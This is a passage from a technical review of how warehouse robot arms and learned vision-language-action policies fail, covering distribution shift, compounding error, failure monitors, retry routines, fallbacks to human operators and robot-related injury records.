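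Constraints matter more because the robot sometimes experiments. The simpler ranking always favours the largest item that will fit the smallest space, so nearly all its data comes from tight fits. To collect data on other cases, the system relaxes its margins or picks a manoeuvre at random up to 5% of the time. Collecting this better data therefore causes some failures. Engineers also have to collect new data as they change the manoeuvres, because the old results no longer describe what the robot does.

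### New situations and growing errors

Training by demonstration adjusts a model until its output matches what a person did in each recorded situation, without directly measuring whether the item ends up in the tote. This approach works as long as the robot stays in situations like the recorded ones.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. In a warehouse, it can come from new packaging, a replaced lamp or a worn suction cup. Agia (2026) writes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that VLAs remain highly sensitive to the shape, position and appearance of objects, to lighting and to the wording of instructions. Designers may be unable to foresee the resulting failures. A policy may still be unreliable when its training data contains similar situations but only a few examples of them.

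Robin's data shows a mild form of the problem. A success model trained on older picks ranked successful picks ahead of failed ones 73% of the time, compared with 76% for a model trained on recent picks. The older training set was also smaller, so age may not explain the whole difference. Engineers also broadened the training data's coverage by replacing about a tenth of the picks with picks from random positions on the package, which raised the same figure for off-centre picks from 80% to 85%.

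An end-to-end policy can also cause its own distribution shift. If the arm moves slightly too far to the left, the next camera image is unlike any in the demonstrations. The policy's next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the arm even further from the situations in the training data. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes T decisions, and in the situations that the demonstrator encountered, the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. If a wrong decision costs at most 1, the policy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

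T² × ε

A policy that makes T decisions has T opportunities to make its first mistake, and after that it may get all the remaining decisions wrong, which is at most T more mistakes. Multiplying the two gives T², and for some tasks the expected number of mistakes does grow in proportion to T².

The remedy they propose is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers let the policy control the robot, and an expert gives the correct action for each situation it gets into. The engineers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. Apart from a small constant, the extra cost is then at most

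u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task, assuming the expert takes over straight afterwards. If mistakes are easy to undo, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If they aren't, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. A suction cup that comes loose while the item is still in its compartment is a mistake the robot can undo, but an item on the floor usually isn't. Collecting corrections also has a cost in a warehouse that it didn't have in the video games on which Ross and colleagues tested DAgger, because a half-trained policy makes its mistakes with real goods.

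A pick might require 200 decisions, and a policy might get each one right 99.95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 90%. A policy that is almost perfect on each decision would therefore make at least one mistake in about one pick in ten. For 99% of picks to be free of mistakes, each decision would have to be right 99.995% of the time.

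With independent errors, this policy makes 0.1 wrong decisions per pick on average. The linear bound gives the same figure if u is 1, but the quadratic bound allows as many as 20. About 90% of picks contain no mistake in either case. The cases differ in the other 10%, where the robot may recover after one mistake or keep making more.

These bounds treat each action as either right or wrong, but a robot arm never reproduces a person's movement exactly, so the size of its error matters. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the worst case is then much worse. For some tasks, the error of ordinary imitation learning grows exponentially with the length of the task, and longer demonstrations don't help. If every step enlarged a deviation by 2%, an error of 1 mm would become about 5 cm after 200 steps. Deviations don't grow like this in every task. For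 example, the side of a compartment can guide an item back into line. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: having the policy commit to several movements at a time, and collecting data that deliberately strays from the ideal path.

In most demonstrations nothing goes wrong, and *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the brittleness of VLAs to training on such recordings. If operators delete every recording in which they fumbled, the model gets no examples of how a person recovers. FLARE adds disturbances to the demonstrations, along with movements that lead back to the task.

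### Demonstrations that conflict

Good demonstrations can also produce a bad policy. Suppose a metal bar stands in front of an item. Half of the operators steer the item safely past the bar 5 cm to the left, and the other half steer it safely past 5 cm to the right. A model trained to minimise the average squared distance from these movements will output their mean, which steers the item into the bar every time.

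Many newer policies avoid averaging by learning the whole range of movements that people demonstrated and drawing one at random. But they draw again for each action chunk, so the robot may start to the left, switch to the right on the next draw and hit the bar anyway. Agia cites collisions as one possible result when a policy's successive outputs contain conflicting ways of doing the task.

### A test with 320 trials

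*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) shows how such problems look on a real robot, a cheap tabletop arm called the SO-101. Yu and Qiu tested three pretrained VLAs and ACT, an older kind of policy that learns only from demonstrations of the task. For each of four tasks, they trained the policies on 100 demonstrations and ran each policy 20 times, for a total of 320 trials. They also counted how often a policy recovered after something went wrong.

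| Policy | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | Successes in 80 trials | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 27 | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 26 | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 41 | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 45 | 8 of 26 |

For every policy, more than 90% of failed trials involved an unstable grip, and more than 90% involved repeated movements that made no progress. Policies also often carried on as though a failed step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to the box after a missed grasp. This happened in 46% of π0.5's failures and 98% of ACT's. Yu and Qiu write that they assigned one main cause to each failed trial, but their percentages add up to far more than 100%, so it's safer to read these causes as symptoms that often occurred together.

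The results fit the theory of compounding error but don't prove it. π0.5 moved a single pen successfully 95% of the time and packed all the snacks 55% of the time. Independent errors at the pen's rate could explain that drop only if the box took about a dozen snacks. Otherwise, either the snacks were harder to grip or one mistake made the next more likely, and the study can't separate these explanations. Its samples are also too small to rank policies with similar results, such as SmolVLA and ACT, which differ by one success in 80.

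The success rates themselves don't carry over to a warehouse. The SO-101 has play in its joints, reacts with a delay and doesn't return to exactly the same position each time. An industrial arm is much more precise, so it should lose its grip less often from such errors. But the tasks were much easier than working in a pod, because there were no elastic bands or tightly packed items, and the policies had been trained on the exact task they were tested on.

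The pattern of failure is more likely to carry over to other hardware, because a better motor doesn't help a policy that doesn't detect that its gripper is empty. π0.5 also kept retrying failed grasps in Sereact's tests, which used different hardware.

### Why repairs are difficult

Robin's engineers could trace many wrong predictions to worn suction cups partly because their model works with a list of named measurements. They had also tried predicting success directly from images, but found it hard to tell why a particular pick had failed. In 2023 the image-based models were also no more accurate. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* notes that a deep model with suitable pretraining has since outperformed the simpler measurement-based model, so engineers may now have to choose between accuracy and a model whose errors they can trace.

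It is also hard to change one behavior of a learned policy without changing others. If a stowing robot runs a hand-written program and crushes light boxes, an engineer can make its grip force depend on the item's weight and leave the rest of the program alone. An end-to-end policy has no separate setting for grip force. The same parameters produce all its movements, so extra training on light boxes may also change how it handles books. Engineers therefore have to retest the old skills after each repair.

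Amazon had this problem with the learned motion policies that had matched Vulcan Pick's hand-written motions in early tests. Park and colleagues had trained those policies on simulated data. In preliminary work, they rebuilt real failures in simulation and trained the policies further on them. A simulated robot can repeat a failure thousands of times without damaging anything, but the value of this training depends on how accurate the simulation is, and soft bags are hard to simulate. *Recova* (2026) instead uses separate policies for the task and for recovery, each trained on its own data. This lets each policy specialise and should also limit how much adding a recovery skill disrupts the main task skill.

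But learned policies may need fewer repairs in the first place. Park and colleagues' policies recovered from near-failures that an engineer might otherwise have had to write special routines to handle.

Hand-written motions can adapt too. Correcting the motion while the arm was moving raised Vulcan Pick's success rate from 86% to 91% of attempted extractions. A learned policy should therefore be compared with a hand-written routine that uses the same kind of feedback. Park and colleagues say only that the success rates were comparable, so the case for learned motion in these pods rests more on its potential than on measured gains.

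### Tracing a failure to its training data

An engineer can't look up the faulty line in a learned policy, but it is possible to estimate which demonstrations led to a failure. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, do this with *influence functions*, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. They run the policy a number of times and score each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action the robot took, they calculate how strongly each demonstration pushed the policy towards it. The influence of a demonstration is then roughly

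the average over all runs of (score of the run × total push towards the actions in that run)

A demonstration gets a negative value if training on it mostly made the policy more likely to take the actions seen in failed runs. Engineers can remove such demonstrations and retrain the policy, and they can use the same calculation to choose which new demonstrations to add.

Some demonstrations harm a policy even though the operator completed the task, perhaps because the operator's approach conflicts with the other recordings or works only under certain conditions. One method for selecting demonstrations was tested on a set of simulated tasks, where policies trained on less than a third of the demonstrations matched the best available results. Experiments on real robots showed similar gains. The method also found misleading patterns in the data, where a policy had learned to respond to something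 that merely happened to accompany the right action.

The estimates are approximate, and every action in a failed run gets the same −1, even the ones that were fine. The method therefore needs enough runs for the scores of harmless actions to average out. A stowing robot makes about 5,000 attempts in a 20-hour day, so a warehouse would have plenty of runs, but a person or an automated system has to label each one correctly. The method also can't supply a movement missing from the data. If no demonstration shows how to free a bag caught on the lip, removing bad examples won't help, and someone has to demonstrate the movement.

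## Detecting a failure and recovering from it

Retraining can prevent a failure from recurring, but a robot also has to handle failures as they happen during a shift. Its software can predict a failure before a movement starts, detect one during the movement, and confirm afterwards where the item ended up. The software then has to choose a response, such as carrying on, trying again, putting the item back or stopping.

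A robot can be good at one of these steps and bad at another. When Amazon's stowing robot drops a soft toy, the cause is usually poor detection. When an elastic band is in the way, the robot often detects the band but carries on, so the problem is the response. Hudson and colleagues are developing a model that predicts what will happen when the item meets the band, so that the robot can abort the stow.

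### Predicting a failure

In a packed compartment, you often can't tell from a picture of the gripper holding an item whether the pick will work, because other goods hide the contact. In *Learning to Grasp in Clutter with Interactive Visual Failure Prediction*, Murray, Gupta and Cakmak had a robot test its grip before taking the item out. The robot closed its gripper, then lifted and pulled the item slightly, and a learned classifier predicted from the video whether the pick would succeed. They used a Stretch RE1, a light mobile arm unrelated to the Boston Dynamics machine, at a warehouse-style picking station.

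Without the test movement, the classifier was right 46% of the time, about as good as guessing. Half a second of movement raised this to 72%, and two seconds raised it to 94% (90% for items that weren't in the training data). The movement helps because a neighbouring item that is stuck to the target moves with it, which touch sensors in the gripper can't detect.

The test takes time, however. When the robot tested every grip and switched to its next choice after a predicted failure, its success rate rose from 57% to 67%, but it picked 44 items an hour instead of 46. Each success rate comes from only 120 picks, so part of the gain may be due to chance.

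With a VLA, engineers can add a check before the arm moves. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts a second model between the policy and the arm. When the policy proposes an action chunk, the second model uses the camera image, the instruction, the robot's position and the proposed movements to estimate whether the chunk is good enough. If it isn't, the policy proposes another, up to a total of five.

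The check caught 98% of bad chunks and wrongly rejected 4.9% of good ones. A chunk counted as bad if a third model, which estimates progress towards the goal, gave it a low score, so the 98% measures agreement with that model rather than with what a person would call a mistake. In 10,000 simulated runs on each of four sets of tasks, the check raised the average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several proposals made little difference, so the improvement came from the check rather than the extra proposals.

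Rejecting a bad proposal helps only if the policy can produce a better one, so the check raised the success rate by only seven percentage points even though it catches 98% of bad chunks. On one set of tasks, it raised the success rate from about 1% to 4%.

If all five proposals fail the check, the robot carries out the one with the highest predicted value. This makes sense in a simulator, where standing still fails the task anyway and nothing gets broken. With a real arm near people, five rejected proposals in a row would be a good reason to stop.

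Engineers can also train a policy to estimate how likely it is to succeed. *CalVLA* (2026) uses task outcomes to train these confidence estimates, without a separate detector. The estimates separated failures from successes better than several alternatives did, but the policy's average success rate fell. In a warehouse, the method would be worthwhile only if the better warnings prevented more problems than the extra failures caused.

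### Signals from the gripper and the cameras

Vulcan Pick has a pressure sensor on its suction tool and a flow meter in the air line. When the cup leaks, more air flows and the pressure inside the cup stays closer to atmospheric pressure. These readings show whether something is attached but not what it is, because a firm seal on the wrong item gives the same readings as one on the right item.

Force sensors at the ends of both arms detect when a tool or an item pushes too hard against something. Their readings alone don't show whether the obstacle is the lip, a neighbouring item or a hand.

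While the stowing robot holds an item, the gap between the gripper's paddles gives the item's width. The software compares this width with the space that the plank has created, and if the space is too small, the robot doesn't try to insert the item. During insertion, the software also monitors the small conveyor belts in the paddles, because a stalled belt suggests that the item has hit a wall.

Only the cameras can follow the items that the robot isn't holding. Vulcan Pick's tracking software outlines every item in the compartment and uses depth readings to locate it in three dimensions. An earlier version tracked individual points on the items' surfaces, but it worked poorly when an item turned and exposed a new side, so Park and colleagues replaced it with a model that tracks whole outlines.

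### Monitoring a learned policy

A monitor can also check the policy's own output for inconsistent plans, as Agia describes. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, the robot carries out eight, and the policy then plans another 16. The last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one, so the two should roughly agree. If they keep disagreeing, the robot is probably behaving erratically.

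Comparing one old plan with one new plan would cause false alarms, because a policy that knows two good routes may happen to draw a different one each time. Agia's monitor therefore draws a whole batch of plans at each step and measures the statistical distance between the two batches. It adds these distances up over the run:

score = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

where D₁ is the distance between the first and second batches, D₂ the distance between the second and third, and so on. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a level that 95% of successful runs stayed below. Engineers don't need any examples of failures to set this up.

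In a simulated task, two robots had to close boxes, some of unfamiliar sizes and proportions. The policy still succeeded in 41% of the runs with unfamiliar boxes. Three monitors that measured the unfamiliarity of the images raised a false alarm in every one of these successful runs. The consistency monitor raised one in only 7% of them and detected 99% of the failures. This difference matters in a warehouse because new products arrive constantly and the robot can handle many of them.

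A policy's actions can also stay consistent while it fails, for example when the robot stands still or puts an item in the wrong place. In tests where most failures were of this kind, the consistency monitor detected only 44% of the failures. Agia's second monitor therefore uses a general-purpose vision-language model to assess whether the robot is still making progress, based on a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit. The two monitors together detected 93% of the failures in these tests.

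On a real robot pushing a chair, the pair detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. These samples are small, and a pair of monitors that detected only 75% of failures would still catch all ten in about one of every 18 such tests. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but far too slow for a slipping item.

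Slips are especially hard to handle for policies that output action chunks. If an item comes loose after a chunk has started, the remaining movements are still those planned for a robot holding it. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the next camera images if the planned movements go well. When the real images keep differing from the prediction, the system raises an alarm and the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk.

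Liu and colleagues tested a monitor that uses images and the robot's planned movements to detect failures in simulated household tasks. They set its threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. The monitor detected 77.9% of failures in time, compared with 48.6% for a version without the planned movements. Replanning when the monitor raised an alarm gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 27.6% for replanning equally often at fixed intervals. Changing how the policy rewrites its plan and remembers earlier steps raised the rate further, to 36.1%.

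*Foresight* (2026) applies a similar idea and includes tests on real robots, but its world model needs so much computing that it may be too slow for fast reactions. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a failure begins, as well as whether the run will fail. The timing helps in choosing a response, because a robot can still save an item that has started to slip, but after the item lands the only response left is to clean up.

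### Confirming the outcome

If a robot doesn't check its results, it records undetected failures as successes, and engineers may later train on those records. Amazon's stowing system takes new images of the compartment after each stow and uses item tracking to label dropped and returned items automatically. Vulcan Pick's workflow checks an item's identity again before the item goes into its tote, and the system reports each success or failure to the warehouse software.

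An immediate check has limits, since an item left hanging out of a compartment may not fall until the pod is somewhere else.

### When most alarms are false

The value of an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. If a fraction f of attempts fail, and a monitor detects a fraction d of the failures but also raises an alarm in a fraction a of the successful attempts, then

share of alarms that are real = d × f / (d × f + a × (1 − f))

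The table applies this to a monitor that detects 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successful attempts.

| Attempts that fail | Real alarms per 1,000 attempts | False alarms per 1,000 attempts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 81 | 45.5 | 64% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. As the robot improves, it fails less often, but the monitor still has just as many chances to raise a false alarm. At a 1% failure rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of the alarms to be real.

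*Pre-VLA*'s check has the same problem. In the test set, 72% of the chunks it rejected were bad. But only about 5% of the chunks in the original data were bad, and at that rate only about half of its rejections would be correct.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the robot responds to them. At 260 attempts an hour and a 1% failure rate, the monitor in the table would raise about 13 false alarms an hour. If the robot tested its grip for two seconds after each one, it would lose less than half a minute an hour. If it called a person each time, it would far exceed the one call an hour that Nomagic's chief scientist considers too many.

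Engineers can therefore run a better test whenever a simple monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the test is right 94% of the time, for good and bad grips alike, and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. At a 1% failure rate, about 74% of the alarms that the test confirms would be real, compared with 15% of all the monitor's alarms. However, the two checks together would detect about 85% of failures, down from 90% with the monitor alone.

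A single false alarm can also spoil a run that was going well, so Liu and colleagues limit how often *CheckVLA* intervenes unnecessarily. Suppose intervening rescued 20% of the runs that would otherwise have failed and spoiled 3% of those that would have succeeded. This would help a policy that fails most of the time. But if a robot failed in fewer than about 13% of its runs, intervening would spoil more runs than it rescued. Vulcan Pick's extraction failure rate is already below that, at 9%.

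Most of these monitors set their thresholds by *conformal calibration*. In its simplest form, engineers collect a number of successful runs and set the threshold at the highest alarm score seen in any of them. If the next successful run is like the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. With 19 earlier runs, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding them all, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%. With ten runs, the number Agia used for the chair robot, the lowest limit this method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

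The guarantee covers the whole run, which matters because a monitor that checks ten times a second for ten seconds has 100 chances to raise a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, nearly 10% of good runs would trigger at least one.

It doesn't cover missed failures, though, and it holds only while conditions match those during calibration. New packaging or a replaced lamp could raise the scores of successful runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered scenes makes it more robust to such changes. Until this is shown to work for warehouse goods, operators would have to recalibrate as conditions change.

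### Retrying a pick

Vulcan Pick's recovery routines are hand-written, and they use the tracked positions of the items in three kinds of situation.

If the cup touches the target but the pressure reading shows a poor seal, the robot tries again. The first contact has often pushed the item backwards or sideways, so the software computes a new grip for the item's current position. Park and colleagues limited the robot to three further attempts, to avoid spending too much time on items it could not grip.

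If the seal was good but the item comes off on the way out, perhaps because it hit the lip, the robot grips it again where it now lies.

If a neighbouring item is about to come out along with the target, the tracking software triggers the robot to pause and push the items back into the compartment. The pressure reading doesn't help in this case because the grip on the target is fine.

Of 5,157 attempted extractions, 4,690 succeeded with these routines, compared with 4,447 without them. The routines turned 243 of 710 failures into successes, or about a third. Both figures cover the same number of attempts, so the lower one was probably calculated from the same attempts by counting those 243 as failures. If so, the benefit is slightly overstated, because some of the attempts that the robot interrupted would have succeeded anyway.

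If each retry had the same 86% chance of success as a first attempt, one retry would have rescued 612 of the 710 failures, and three would have left only about two. Some failures, such as a crushed box, can't be retried. But even if all 243 rescues were of missed picks, the routines rescued only 44% of all missed picks.

Retries do worse than this because whatever caused the first failure is usually still there. A narrow box still has a narrow front, a porous bag still leaks, and an item as tall as its compartment still has to clear the lip. The same software also plans the retry, so if it got the item's shape wrong the first time, it may well do so again.

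An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 90% of picks are easy and succeed 95% of the time, while 10% are hard and succeed 7% of the time. The average success rate is 86%, the same as Vulcan Pick's without recovery. But two thirds of the failures are hard picks, so a single retry fixes only 36% of all failures.

A retry is more useful if it changes something that might have caused the failure. Murray and colleagues' robot recovered from about a quarter of its failures by switching to a different gripping point or gripper width. Amazon's stowing robot can try a different compartment. If an item doesn't go in, the gripper's belts run backwards to pull it out, and a conveyor returns it to a buffer with 32 slots. The planner can then match it with another compartment or wait for another pod.

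About two thirds of the robot's failed stows ended with the item still in the gripper and available for another attempt. Returning the item to the buffer works well if the compartment caused the failure, for example because a long, rigid item was blocking the plank. If the item being stowed caused it, the next attempt may fail too, so some items leave the system for people to stow.

### Learning to recover

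Hand-written routines cover only the situations engineers have anticipated. Nomagic uses its VLA to handle some of the others. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, goes further by training a policy on its own successes and failures. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control to prevent or correct a serious mistake. A second model, called a *value function*, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a large penalty for attempts that end in failure. This makes it possible to score each action:

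advantage = expected steps left before − steps taken − expected steps left after

If the model predicts 40 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 25, the advantage is 40 − 10 − 25 = +5, because the robot has saved five steps. If the item slips and the model predicts 60 more steps instead, the advantage is −30. This method can locate the mistake in a failed run, unlike one that gives every action in the run the same bad score.

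The engineers then train the policy on all the data, including the failures. They label each action "good" if its advantage was above a threshold, and they always label the experts' corrections "good". When the robot works, its policy receives the "good" label as an input, so it produces movements like those labeled "good" in training.

Amin and colleagues say that human corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything. Taking over from the robot disrupts the run, even experts are inconsistent, and their corrections don't improve subtler qualities such as speed. The robot's own attempts provide information about those qualities.

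On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks an hour and failed about half as often. It once made espresso for 13 hours straight, but one run isn't enough to estimate how long it works on average before it needs help. The robot improved less at assembling cardboard boxes for use in a factory, the task closest to warehouse work. The company ran all of these tests on its own model, and none involved picking from a crowded shelf.

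The method updates the policy between rounds of data collection, not after every action. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that this lets engineers validate each new version before the robot uses it. In a warehouse, it would also keep the policy from changing in the middle of a shift.

Murray and colleagues trained a robot on shelf-picking, using their grip classifier's predictions as the reward. After 50 rounds of 64 grasps, the success rate had risen from 57% to 73%, and the robot picked 58 items an hour instead of 46. That made it faster than the version that tested every grip during normal work, and at least as successful. Testing grips without completing the picks also made data easier to collect. People had to step in six times an hour instead of 24, and 96% of the automatic labels were correct.

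### When recovery is dangerous

After a failure, an item may be loose and a person may be on the way to help, so a movement that is harmless in normal work can be dangerous during recovery.

Each retry is another chance to drop or damage something. If every attempt had a 3% chance of causing a defect, one attempt and three retries would have an 11% chance of causing at least one. The real figure is probably higher, because the items that need retries are harder to handle. Vulcan Pick also retries opening the elastic bands until it succeeds or reaches a limit. The hook that opens them is a main cause of severe damage, so each retry repeats one of the robot's riskiest movements. End-to-end policies such as π0.5 may keep repeating a failed grasp indefinitely unless engineers add a retry counter outside the policy.

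Pressing harder after a failed attempt is another risk. In the stack of battery cells with a 15-newton limit, each extra millimetre of travel added about 5 newtons. If a first attempt at 8 newtons didn't produce a seal and the robot went 1 mm deeper each time, the second retry would reach 18 newtons. A safe retry routine would need the same force limit for every attempt.

Even stopping can make an arm drop the item it is carrying. If an arm moving a 2 kg item at one metre per second stops in 0.05 seconds, the item pulls on the suction cup with about 40 newtons. The shopping robot's suction tool could withstand only about 20 newtons of sideways load. The arm must still stop if a person is in the way, but if the alarm concerns only the goods, it may be better to slow down gently or lower the item first.

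People can also misread a pause. Vulcan Pick stops when a neighbouring item is coming out, but soon moves again to push the items back. *Pre-VLA* raised the average decision time from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, and the delay would be longer when the check rejects several proposals in a row. An arm waiting for a new plan looks the same as one that has stopped for good, so a nearby worker might reach in to free the item as the arm starts moving again.

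A *safe state* is a condition that a robot can enter and hold without endangering anyone. A pause for replanning is not a safe state, because the arm can move again as soon as the software has a new plan. Such a restart is harmless in a fenced cell while the gate is shut, but a stopped arm is not enough protection for a worker who goes in to clear a fault.

In *CheckVLA*, the robot continues with the old movements after an alarm while the policy computes new ones, because stopping would interrupt the task. This is reasonable if a cup is slipping, but not if the images differ from the prediction because a person's arm has appeared in them.

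Learned recovery is also harder to anticipate than a fixed routine. Engineers can list the movements that Vulcan Pick might make after a failed grip and check each one for places where it could trap a hand, but a learned recovery policy may produce a movement that nobody has listed. The false alarm guarantee for *CheckVLA* covers only the first unnecessary intervention in a run that would have succeeded. Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't extend to repeated interventions or to safety after a repair, so it doesn't address this risk. *Physical AI* concludes that learned predictors can't replace independent safety mechanisms.

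## Handing failed tasks to people

A *fallback* takes over when a robot's policy can't or shouldn't continue. It makes sense to try fallbacks in order, starting with those that keep people farthest from the machine. Software can screen out hard items in advance. If one gets through, the robot can skip it, and the warehouse software can give the job to a manual station. The robot can also switch to a simpler routine, such as a slow, hand-coded motion instead of a learned one. If that doesn't work, a remote operator can look through the cameras and help. The last resort is to send someone to the machine.

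A learned policy can also be the fallback. Nomagic uses a VLA for situations where its robots used to get stuck.

An *intervention* is any occasion when a person must act, remotely or in person, before the robot can continue. A count of interventions can therefore include both clicking on a screen and walking into the robot's cell, which carry very different risks.

### Screening out hard items

Vulcan Pick's screening works from fairly poor pictures. The camera towers have three ordinary colour cameras and no depth sensor, and the elastic bands are still closed. Park and colleagues run four checks on these pictures, and an item must pass all of them:

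1. The software can identify the item, using the same recognition network as at the station.
2. Nothing blocks the item. If the compartment holds several copies of a product, one unobstructed copy is enough.
3. The item has room to move. A learned model estimates depth from a single flat picture. Its training pictures showed the bands, but the correct answers came from the same scenes without them, so it learned to estimate what lies behind. Software then measures the free space above and beside the item.
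4. A suction cup can hold the item. The estimated depth is too coarse for planning an exact grip, so another network predicts how likely each point in the picture is to offer a usable surface. It learned this from grips that the station's software had generated with better cameras.

These checks cut planning failures from more than 60% of requests to under 20%.

The remaining refusals cause extra work because they come after the pod has reached the station and the bands are open. A mobile robot then has to take the pod to a manual station. At 1,000 requests a day, a 19% refusal rate could require up to 190 extra trips a day, although one trip may serve several requests.

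Stricter checks would reduce these trips but send people more items that the robot could have picked. If each of the four checks wrongly rejected 5% of suitable items, and the errors were independent, together they would reject about 19%. These mistakes are hard to notice because a rejected item never reaches the robot. Park and colleagues plan to relax the checks as the robot improves.

Screening also leaves people with more of the hard picks, such as buried items, tight fits and near-identical packages, so their picking rate may fall even if they work just as well as before. Comparing their speed with the robot's would then be misleading, because the robot gets easier picks.

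### Asking a remote operator

Remote help works best when the robot is physically able to do the task but its software can't make a judgement. In about 3% of Vulcan Pick's requests (roughly 200 of 6,561), the software couldn't identify the item with enough confidence. A person looking at the picture could probably settle many of these cases in seconds. In another 8%, the software found no safe grip. A remote operator has the same suction cup, so their judgement wouldn't help much. They also can't retrieve an item from the floor beyond the arm's reach.

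Delay limits what an operator can do by steering the arm directly. If a correction takes half a second to reach an arm moving at 250 mm per second, the arm travels 12.5 cm, about 40% of the width of a compartment, before it responds. So it is usually better for the operator to choose a grip or approve a plan and leave the movement to the robot's control system.

The cameras also give a narrow view. A wrist camera that shows a compartment well may not show the floor behind the arm or a colleague at the gate. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US workplace safety agency's manual for inspectors, notes that a worker may command a robot to move left and see it move right, because the robot's left isn't the worker's left. A camera mounted on a moving wrist could make this confusion more likely.

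Remote help saves labour only if one operator serves many robots, but then the robots may have to wait. Suppose each working robot calls for help once an hour on average, at random times, and calls last two minutes on average, with random variation. Standard queueing theory gives these results for one operator:

| Robots | Average wait before help starts | Robots stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
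| 10 | 0.8 minutes | 0.4 |
| 20 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 |
| 40 | 19 minutes | 10 |

Going from 10 to 20 robots adds less than two minutes to the wait for remote help, but going from 20 to 40 adds more than 15 minutes. Long before such a wait ends, someone on the floor may decide it's quicker to go into the cell and free the item by hand. Understaffing the remote desk can therefore lead more people to enter the cells.

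Robots that fail less often reduce technicians' workload but also give them less practice. If 20 technicians share one jam a day, each clears a jam about once every 20 working days, and it may be an unusual one. They may forget steps that they would remember if they did the job every morning. Frequent practice is also risky. OSHA's manual names over-familiarity as the most common problem, with workers getting so used to a robot that they put themselves in a hazardous position. Technicians therefore need regular drills even when robots rarely fail, and supervision when robots fail often.

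### From a dropped item to a person in the cell

Somebody has to pick up every item that a stowing robot drops. The robots that Hudson and colleagues describe stowed 224 items an hour with 85.86% of attempts succeeding, which means about 261 attempts an hour. An item ended up on the floor in 3.77% of attempts, so

items on the floor per hour = 261 × 0.0377 ≈ 9.8

This estimate can't be more precise than "about ten an hour" because it combines an average speed for March 2025 with outcomes from the latest 100,000 attempts, which may have involved fuller pods or different goods.

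Ten drops an hour may also require fewer than ten entries into the robot's area, because workers may be able to reach some items from outside and can leave the others until there are several to collect at once. How often people go in therefore depends on the warehouse's rules as well as the robot.

If isolating the cell's power, collecting the items and restarting takes five minutes, sending a worker in after every drop would add 49 minutes of stoppage to each hour of stowing and cut output by about 45%. No operator could accept a loss that large. One visit per hour of stowing would add only five minutes, and one every four hours would add little more than a minute per hour. At this drop rate, workers therefore have to either leave items on the floor for a while or skip the isolation and risk injury.

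A jam is harder to postpone, because the robot may do no useful work until someone clears it. Workers also can't leave fallen items for an hourly round if the items block the mobile robots that bring the pods. OSHA's manual lists time pressure as a source of hazards. Workers in a hurry to resume production may miss a shutdown step or not notice where a colleague is standing.

Even without improving the robot's grip, engineers can make failures less likely to require a worker to enter the cell. Vulcan Pick's conveyor catches most of the items that would otherwise fall to the floor. Park and colleagues note, however, that returning wrongly extracted items to their compartments still adds to operating costs. A sloping floor or a hatch could bring fallen items to the edge of a cell, where a worker could collect them without going in.

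### Injury records

If failures lead to injuries by bringing people into the cell, many injuries should happen while someone is clearing a fault or doing maintenance. The most useful count is in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), which found 41 deaths involving robots in a national census of fatal work injuries. The descriptions of 24 of these deaths (59%) mention maintenance. Seventeen of the 24 give the type of maintenance, and 12 of those 17 deaths happened during unjamming, sensor cleaning or troubleshooting.

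These counts are minimums, because some descriptions were very short. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that, but the increase may only reflect fuller reports. Layne also thinks the keyword search probably missed some deaths involving robots.

The figures support the argument, but less strongly than they might seem to. A fenced robot can hardly hit anyone outside the fence, so most deaths involving fenced robots were bound to happen inside it. The records help explain why people were there, but they can't show how dangerous each entry was, because the census doesn't count entries that ended safely.

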